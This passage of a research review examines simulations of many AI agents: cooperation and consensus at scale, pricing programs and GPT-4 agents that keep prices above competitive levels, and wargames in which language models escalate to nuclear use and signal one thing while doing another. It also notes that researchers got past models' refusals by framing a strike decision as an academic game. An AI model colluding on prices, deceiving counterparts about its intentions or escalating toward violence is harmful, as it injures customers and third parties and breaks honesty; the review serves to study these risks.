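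| Group size | Own return on one token | Chance of another round must exceed | Chance that somebody lapses in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 33% | 4% |
| 64 | 0.03 | 49% | 47% |
| 256 | 0.008 | 50% | 92% |

With 64 players, a group this unforgiving would last about two rounds on average. A more tolerant group would survive honest mistakes, but deliberate free riders could pass off their free riding as honest mistakes.

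### Nine thousand strategies written as code

Prompting 256 agents in every round is expensive, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model to write complete strategies, first in English and then as programs. They asked for strategies that put the group first in half of the requests and selfish ones in the other half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The programs played for 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. Their input included how many players had cooperated, but not which ones.

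In the public goods game, the total earnings of groups running Claude's or GPT's programs collapsed once the share of group-minded programs fell to around 40 per cent. Gemini's selfish programs were more willing to contribute and did fairly well even without any group-minded ones. A developer could run this kind of check before release, and also read the programs and reject dangerous ones.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another. Each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. They ran this simulation only with groups of 4 and 64. Welfare below is the group's total earnings, scaled from 0 per cent (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best). In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the players pay to prevent a disaster.

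| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

The lower return on a contribution does not fully explain this. In the public goods game, a free rider earns exactly one token more per round than a contributor in the same group, whether the group has 4 members or 64. Users who copy higher earners should therefore gradually move towards free riding at both sizes.

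Small groups probably help cooperation survive because some of them happen to contain only group-minded users, as Willis and colleagues suggest. If half of all users are group-minded, this will be true of about one in 16 random groups of four. Such groups can do so well that others copy their members. A random group of 64 would be entirely group-minded only about once in 18 quintillion draws, so in practice there is never a fully cooperative group of that size to copy.

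The simulation leaves out most of what holds large human groups together. The programs cannot talk, recognise individuals or revise their strategies during a game, and the users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. The exact figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, but larger groups also did worse at the other settings the team tried. The result is a warning about large populations without institutions, but it does not show how much institutions would help.

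### Gossip that stops arriving

Reputation can restrain free riders, but only if news of their behaviour reaches the people who deal with them next. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, divide the effect of such a mechanism into two parts:

effect = exposure × response

Exposure is the share of decisions for which the agent has the relevant information, and response is how much that information changes the decision. If information arrives by several routes, their effects add up, with a correction for any interaction.

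Wu and Xiao first tried this in a simulation of simple rule-following agents. An agent whose partner gave nothing reported this to four others chosen at random. An agent that had heard such a report about its current partner was only a fifth as likely as usual to give. The usual probability of giving averaged 0.65, so the response was a fall of 0.52. Multiplying this response by exposure gives values very close to the effects they measured.

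| Source of information | Exposure | Exposure × response | Measured change in giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 10 agents | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Gossip, 1,000 agents | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | about 0.93 | −0.48 | about −0.48 |

The agents in the larger population had almost never heard about their current partner, and were no more forgiving than agents in the smaller one. With a public record, agents stayed informed at every population size tested.

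The population size at which gossip fails should be proportional to the number of agents who hear each report multiplied by how long they remember it. For example, gossip should fail at the same size whether three agents remember a report for 20 rounds or six remember it for 10, because the product is 60 in both cases. In the simulation, two systems with equal products both failed at about 63 agents. The prediction was far off in an earlier version of the test, where each agent could hold only 20 reports, so new ones probably pushed out old ones. The rule worked after Wu and Xiao removed the memory limit and changed how they defined failure. Real agents have limited memories, so the rule may overestimate how large a population gossip can serve.

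For language models, researchers can calculate exposure from the simulation's code, but they have to measure the response. Wu and Xiao measured it one decision at a time. Their main model usually gave to a partner it knew nothing about, but stopped giving after one report that this partner had kept everything. The same report about somebody else had no detectable effect. They then placed language-model agents in a small society with one agent programmed never to give. With 8 agents, the gossip led to ten refusals to give, some aimed at agents that had themselves refused. With 64 agents, there were 945 decisions, and no report reached anyone who could act on it. They ran the full society with language models only at these two sizes, so its behaviour at a thousand agents remains a prediction.

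One of the predictions they recorded in advance failed. They expected Claude Sonnet 5 to ignore population size when it read how many participants had complained about a partner. It had done so when the report gave only a number, but when the report added a percentage, the model reacted to the percentage instead. In one set of tests, it always gave to a partner whom 25 of 1,000 participants had reported and never to one whom 25 of 40 had reported. A public record that expresses complaints as percentages could therefore lose its effect in a large population, even if every agent reads it.

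The measured response can also change within days. In Wu and Xiao's tests with no information about the partner, one model's giving rate rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 in that time, although they requested the model under the same name. A silent update may be the reason, but they had not logged the exact version in their earliest tests. The jump is larger than the 28-point difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash in Affonso's study, a gap that looks like progress between generations. A bad report about the partner still reduced giving, so the direction of the main effect was steadier. Claims about direction are therefore a better basis for extrapolation than claims about levels.

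### Agreement among a thousand agents

In the gossip simulation, the response stayed fixed while exposure shrank. The consensus experiment that Öz described keeps exposure complete, because each agent sees the current choice of every other agent before making its own. Only the response can weaken as the group grows. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that nearly all of the models they tested followed the same curve. If *m* is the lead of option A over option B, as a share of the group, an agent chooses A with probability

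*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

The majority force, *β*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of agents favour A, so that *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 1, an agent picks A about 60 per cent of the time, so the split stays the same. With *β* = 3, it picks A 77 per cent of the time and the majority grows. With *β* = 0.5, it picks A only 55 per cent of the time and the majority gradually disappears. Reaching complete agreement in a reasonable time requires a *β* of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

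For most models, the majority force fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop reaching agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The limit tended to rise with a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. There is less evidence for the largest groups, since the team timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents.

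The reason for the limit is in dispute. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because models can detect a strong majority in a group of any size but have more trouble detecting a weak one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues found earlier that accuracy on simple counting tasks did not fall much as lists grew longer, and they link the weakening to the social setting in the prompt. Giving the agents a tally of the votes instead of the list would help settle this. If perception is the cause, a tally should allow much larger groups to agree.

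A greater ability to agree is not always good. De Marzo told Öz that agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone, even if each one is well aligned. The experiment did not test this, since its agents lost nothing by conforming.

The experiment also shows why researchers cannot extrapolate ability and group size separately. A group-size limit measured with Llama 3 70B would have been wrong by a factor of more than 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models don't always have higher limits, since GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo but has a lower one. Under the experiment's conditions, a group of 500 agents that agrees quickly when running on GPT-4 Turbo might never agree after an upgrade to GPT-4o.

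## Pricing algorithms, a proxy checked against real markets

Pricing software is one of the few areas where researchers have checked predictions about stronger or larger groups of agents. Simulations showed that competing pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. Economists then looked for the same effect at real petrol stations.

### How a program learns a price

Most of these simulations use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow if the program takes that action in that situation and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each action, the program looks at the profit it made and the situation it is now in, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

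*Q*new(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × *Q*old(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*old(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the old situation, *a* the action, *π* the profit just earned and *s*′ the new situation. The term with "max" is the highest estimate in the new situation's row. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor *δ* sets how much profit one period later counts relative to profit now.

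Suppose a cell holds the value 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the new row is 5.2. With *α* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The estimate rises slightly because the outcome, valued at 5.24, was slightly better than the old estimate of 5.

A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never test whether another was better. Designers therefore make it sometimes choose at random, frequently at first and then less and less. Once this random exploration ends, the program stops testing the actions it has ruled out.

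### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each sold its own version of a product that cost 1 to make. In every period, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the previous period. Those two prices could combine in 225 ways (15 × 15), so a table with a cell for each possible choice in each situation had 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

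Two benchmarks follow from the demand formula. If each firm sets the best price for a single period, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between the two with the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

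For example, if a firm would earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly but actually earns 28, the profit gain is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.8. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms do as well as a monopolist.

The team tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across all combinations, and 0.85 in the setting the team examined most closely. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. It fell below 0.6 when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

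Most economists call high prices collusion only if there is also a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices up and punishes those that cut them. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

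Two further tests supported this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, priced close to the competitive level. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list.

### A punishment, or a price cut that nobody tries

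Prices can also stay high because the programs have failed to learn something. Suppose a program tries a price cut several times while its rival is still choosing at random, and happens to do badly. The estimate for that cut is then too low. If exploration ends before the program corrects it, the program will never try the cut again, however profitable it would now be. No threat is holding the price up. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves

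 that play can lock in at high prices in this way once exploration ends, with any number of firms, and gives a lower bound on how likely that is.

Several experiments suggest that high prices can result from how pricing programs learn. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced seemingly collusive prices to the way the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted programs calculate after each period what every other price would have earned, and update their estimates for those prices as well. Prices fell to the competitive level. Since only the learning procedure had changed, the high prices in their market had come from the programs' incomplete information about what other prices would earn.

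The most thorough test of the punishment reading is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), which trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. The programs again reached high prices, averaging about 1.78, which is two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. By the demand formula, that price gives a profit gain of about 0.87, which is more than two thirds because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The programs also responded to a forced price cut as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

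Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival reacted the same way it had to a price cut, by lowering its own price and then returning to its earlier level. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same reaction. Theory allows a rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price, but a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more.

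The tables suggest a simpler explanation. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same short cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned to them after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a system merely returning to its usual prices would not overshoot, whereas their programs responded to small price cuts by setting even lower prices. That argument is weaker now that a price rise is known to produce the same dip.

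The two teams also disagree about whether a rival could exploit the programs. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of the sessions neither program could gain by deviating from the prices they had settled on, and concluded that there was little to exploit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best long-run plan against each program's fixed table and found that it would raise profit by 17.5 per cent on average. They think the earlier check missed plans that keep deviating because it looked only at single deviations from the usual prices. Shorter training also explains part of the difference. When they used the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent, though they tested only five pairs this way.

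I find the case against deterrence persuasive for these programs, though customers are harmed either way. The cause of the high prices matters mainly for extrapolation, because the same simulated prices support opposite predictions about more capable agents depending on what produced them. If prices stay high because neither program has found a profitable cut, a more capable program might find it and bring prices down. If they stay high because each program avoids cuts that the other would punish, a more capable program might be better at keeping them high.

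### Eight years of practice

With mid-range settings, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Prices began to rise well before then, but a shop that changes its prices once a day would still have to wait too long for the rise to begin.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel press this point in *Artificial Collusion*, finding that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Competitors also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers considered outperforms Q-learning. In their view, firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate this closely, and regulators can already prosecute such agreements.

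Firms could train their pricing programs in a simulator before using them, but what a program learns with one competitor seems to help little at first against another. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs were still learning, and they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, and prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels and stayed there. Testing a program against its training partner is therefore a poor guide to how it will price against other competitors.

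The result also depends on how many prices the programs can choose from. With 200 prices instead of 15, and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.7 with 100 prices, but they let the programs learn until their behaviour settled.

It is also unclear how many firms use anything like this. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on the subject use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in real pricing. In 2020, then, a sceptic could reasonably have called algorithmic collusion an artifact of the simulations.

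### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at the German petrol stations, using a public database of every station's prices. The database does not record which stations bought pricing software, so the researchers had to infer it from structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing pattern changes abruptly and stays changed. For example, a station might suddenly go from changing its price four times a day to ten. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software spread.

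Simply comparing stations with and without breaks could overstate the software's effect, because an owner who expects a good year may both buy software and raise prices. Assad and colleagues therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters as an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but is otherwise unrelated to local conditions. A brand's decision to introduce the software across the country tells us little about whether a particular station was about to have a good year. The method fails if headquarters simultaneously changed something else that affects margins, such as a loyalty scheme.

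An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors gives the rise of 28 per cent already mentioned, along with the results for other kinds of market:

| Market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Stations with local competitors | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

A margin of 8 cents a litre would become a little over 10 cents with a 28 per cent rise.

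The differences between the rows are more informative than any single figure. If margins rose because the software helped stations judge what drivers would pay, or because of a loyalty scheme introduced at the same time, they should also have risen at stations without competitors. If the software gave its owner an advantage over a slower rival, one adopter in a two-station market might have been enough to raise margins. Margins rose only where both competing stations used the software, as one would expect if it weakened competition.

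The study cannot show how it did so. The researchers observed prices, not the programs, and firms rarely disclose which algorithms they use. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have failed to discover that cuts would be profitable, as in the simulations above. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another possibility, that two stations bought from the same supplier, whose software then coordinated them. Even simple rules that react quickly can raise prices, because a station gains little from a cut that its neighbour matches within minutes. Hammond and colleagues' interpretation, that the algorithms had learned to collude, is one of these explanations. In their own summary, Clark and Ershov write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

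We also can't tell whether the simulation got the size of the effect right. Calculating the profit gain requires the competitive and monopoly profits, which researchers can work out in a simulated market but not for two stations in a Bavarian village. Suppose the competitive margin is 8 cents and sales stay the same. A 28 per cent rise in the margin is then a profit gain of 0.56 if the monopoly margin is 12 cents, and 0.19 if it is 20 cents.

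The stations began adopting the software in 2017, three years before Calvano and colleagues published, so their result was not a forecast that later came true. But Waltman and Kaymak had already given the general warning in 2008, when they reported that Q-learning firms held back output and so raised prices. This happened even when the programs had no memory and so could not have punished rivals.

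### Language models as price setters

The objection about training time does not apply to language models, because a firm can give one a price list and a few instructions and use it the same day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent knew its own costs, saw prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its competitor was a program.

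Prices rose above the competitive level in sessions of only 300 periods, and how far they rose depended on small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. Another encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to those of a monopolist. When asked, agents given the first version could also state that undercutting a competitor sells more, so they did not lack the information in the second.

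A shopkeeper could choose the first version in good faith. Asking the model for reassurance would not help much, because GPT-4's reply to such a question was that it would not help anyone collude.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the sessions and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone could not have moved prices in both directions. Writing about avoiding price wars therefore does affect the agents' prices, but it accounts for only part of the increase. The agents wrote about this in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

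The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. When a competitor lowered its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first version of the instructions lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and one with the second version by about 0.2 cents. Under the market's demand formula, an agent at the monopoly price that undercut its rival for one period would gain roughly three times what it would lose from the stronger of these responses. These responses are averages and may understate the reaction to a large cut. If they don't, the agents, like the Q-learning programs, were passing up profit by not undercutting, and they mostly didn't carry out the threat they wrote about in their notes.

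Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24, but in an August 2026 revision they report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning. This counts against the hope that more capable models would compete prices down, at least in this market. The results also held with random noise, unequal firms and competitors that used different algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a different form of the problem, in which agents deciding how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them.

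Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Researchers have begun to look for remedies, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). But no one has yet done the equivalent of the petrol study for language models, so their high prices have been observed only in simulated markets.

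### What made the comparison possible

In the pricing case, a simulation produced an outcome that many people thought unlikely, and data from a real market were later consistent with it. The simulation did not show how large the effect would be, how fast it would appear or what would cause it. Even so, the early simulations would have given a regulator good reason to start collecting data on petrol prices.

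That comparison depended on conditions that are mostly missing for highly capable agents. A pricing program only chooses a price, both in the simulation and in the real market. An agent that negotiates supply contracts can make threats, hide information, form alliances or go to court. If a simulation leaves out the option the agent would have used, researchers get no warning of it.

Economic theory also gave the researchers a competitive price and a monopoly price, so they could say what counted as too high. Nobody can calculate the corresponding benchmarks for a thousand agents that manage their owners' investments, contracts and disputes. A single scale from 0 to 1 also would not separate welcome cooperation among these agents from cooperation that harms other people.

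In Germany, some petrol stations adopted the pricing software and others did not, and a public database recorded prices before and after. The country had many separate local markets, including some with one station and some with two. Assad and colleagues needed the stations that did not adopt the software to distinguish its effect from a general rise in margins. If a new AI model reaches millions of users in the same week, researchers will have no unaffected group to compare them with, and if its agents all deal with one another, there may be only one market to observe.

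Some of this could be arranged in advance. Companies could introduce agents in some regions before others and keep records that outside researchers can use. Regulators could also demand the programs and test them in a copy of the market, which Calvano and colleagues point out was never possible with human managers. A test of pricing agents could sensibly include changing their partners and forcing their prices up as well as down. These measures would still reveal an effect only after it had begun, which is tolerable when the harm is a few extra cents on a litre of petrol.

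## Wargames with models and with people

Economists could compare simulated pricing with data from real petrol stations, but nobody has comparable data on AI agents in charge of a war, and no two states have fought a nuclear war. Strategists have long used wargames when they lack such data. Players control the sides in an invented conflict and face the consequences of their choices. Researchers studying AI agents use some wargames in which language models play rival leaders, and others in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves.

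### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model play eight invented nations at once. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and could send private messages. A separate model then summarized the consequences, and the next day's prompts included that summary. The prompts stated that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

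The team tested five models from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a calm world with no initial crisis. Most of the models escalated even from the calm start, often suddenly. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably affected these choices, so the results are not strong evidence of how AI agents would generally act in such posts.

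### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most widely reported study of this kind is a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

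Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do (the signal) and privately chooses what it will really do (the action). Both sides move at the same time, so neither can react to the other until the next turn.

The models choose from 30 described actions, which run from complete surrender through sanctions and border clashes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Each action has a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models do not see. The side that chose the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Once a side takes any nuclear-level action, even a warning, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident pushes the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knows that the escalation was unintended.

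Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic attack, which would destroy cities, in 76 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

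Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents stepped back after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Signals were also unreliable in a way that would make it hard for a trusting opponent to respond well. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time.

### The effect of a deadline

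Some games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. Others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

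Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much under a deadline. The average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198. Claude beat GPT-5.2 three times without a deadline and lost to it three times with one, so the games that account for GPT-5.2's rise also account for most of Claude's fall. Against Gemini, Claude's record only slipped from 3–0 to 2–1.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, but none of the four open-ended ones. If the deadline made no difference and the wins fell at random, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one, because the study makes many comparisons.

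The larger problem is that the deadline games also used different stories. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, the leader's government faced destruction, and the prompt included the advice that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions earlier rounds in which nothing enforced the deadline, and GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. This suggests that the deadline matters, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Playing each story both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

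Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Whatever the cause, the practical lesson for developers is that a model can look harmless in one set of crises and still use nuclear weapons in every game of another, as GPT-5.2 did.

### What the 95 per cent includes

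The design of the games is a bigger weakness of the 95 per cent figure than their small number. Twenty games out of 21 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to nearly 100 per cent, so more games of the same design would probably have produced a high figure too.

Payne counts any action with a value of 450 or more as crossing the threshold of tactical use. But two of the actions above that line are a threat against cities and a final warning, so a game could count as crossing it even if neither side fired a weapon.

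Accidents raise the count further. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents can only make an action more aggressive, and that there were 46 in the 21 games. An accident of three steps turns the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

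The percentage of games in which a model crosses a given threshold also rises with the length of the games. According to the same post, even the most aggressive model chose an action at or above the tactical threshold at most 11 per cent of the time. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one crossing.

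The scoring may also help explain why nobody conceded. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes as much, and the game does not count deaths. The models were not given the exact rule, but the game showed them how territory shifted after every turn. But they were not simply trying to gain territory, since GPT-5.2 kept holding back in open-ended games even though it repeatedly lost them that way.

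Payne writes that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all the findings with statistical confidence. Publicity tends to leave out such caution. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* (2026), for example, described nuclear escalation as "near-universal".

### Other ways of asking about a nuclear strike

Later studies that posed the decision differently got very different frequencies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short descriptions of crises and had them recommend one of five responses. The models produced about 380,000 answers, some of them on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) scripted the first nine rounds of a game and let the model choose only the last move, against an enemy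 that could not retaliate.

| Study | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | An action at or above the tactical threshold, by either side | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model |
| Touchent | Launching nuclear weapons | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, situation and language |

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of Payne's open-ended games and all of his deadline games. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every situation and language. A launch guaranteed victory at no risk, and the prompt stated that the leadership expected to win.

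Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese when the two sides were evenly matched. When its side was already winning, telling it to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an otherwise identical English prompt telling it to reason in Japanese led to a rate of 37 per cent. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, which also let the models know that nothing real was at stake.

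Repeating a question can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A single game is weak evidence of what a model would do if it faced the same crisis again.

### Would people have done better?

Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the restraint of human leaders since 1945. But no people played his game, and people who knew that nobody would die might have used the weapons too. A fair comparison would put people and models in the same simulated crisis.

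In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to changes in the scenario, and didn't properly account for differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious about the first finding, writing that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. Either way, we learn more about escalation from this comparison than from a high score in a game that no human has played.

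Rivera and colleagues cite 2021 research by John Emery, who found that wargames with heavy computer automation had been more likely to end in nuclear use. He suggested that computer models leave out non-material harms, and that people need to feel the weight of a decision to exercise moral judgement.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest instead that language models behave as they do because the published strategic writing they learn from contains a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training a model further on texts about ending wars and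 having it play the wargame again.

Their main objection is that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because a wargame studies human judgement and a game between models yields data about models. They also misread Payne as blaming human feedback for the escalation, when he proposes that it restrained GPT-5.2. Payne appears not to have published a reply to them or to the LessWrong post. In February he had told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is handing launch authority to a chatbot, and that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

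The objection is strong when the goal is to predict what presidents will do but, as with simulated societies, much weaker when it is to predict how AI agents will behave.

### People who play companies and governments

Wargames with human players are a way to study the decisions that will surround advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what they learned from running 43 games of Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Participants play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. A game takes four to five hours on average.

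During a session, the teams compete for researchers, computing power and data. They negotiate with and often spy on one another, and the theft of AI models or the methods behind them is one of the most common events. Companies tend to stress safety when they talk to governments and neglect it internally. American and Chinese companies usually end up siding with their own governments. Several teams often develop the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the bloc that fears losing may use military force to stop the other from deploying it.

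The facilitators conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between rivals, which usually happens only when governments impose it. Deception is common even when the teams agree to slow down. The facilitators also say running the games has made them considerably more worried about a race leading to war.

These conclusions come from the memories of three senior facilitators, which a specialist in such interviews helped them record. The facilitators both ran the games and interpreted them, and one of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game also sets up race-like conditions, so the players' racing is partly a result of its design. How agreements broke down is more informative, because the rules do not dictate it.

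The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, runs a similar tabletop exercise. Participants play roles such as the US president, the head of a leading AI company, or the AI systems. They decide what their characters do over the next few months, a facilitator works out the results, and the story continues from there. The group used the exercise while developing its scenario to see how people in those positions might react to one another. A surprising move can reveal something missing from a written scenario, but it does not show how likely the move is.

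### Good for finding options, bad for odds

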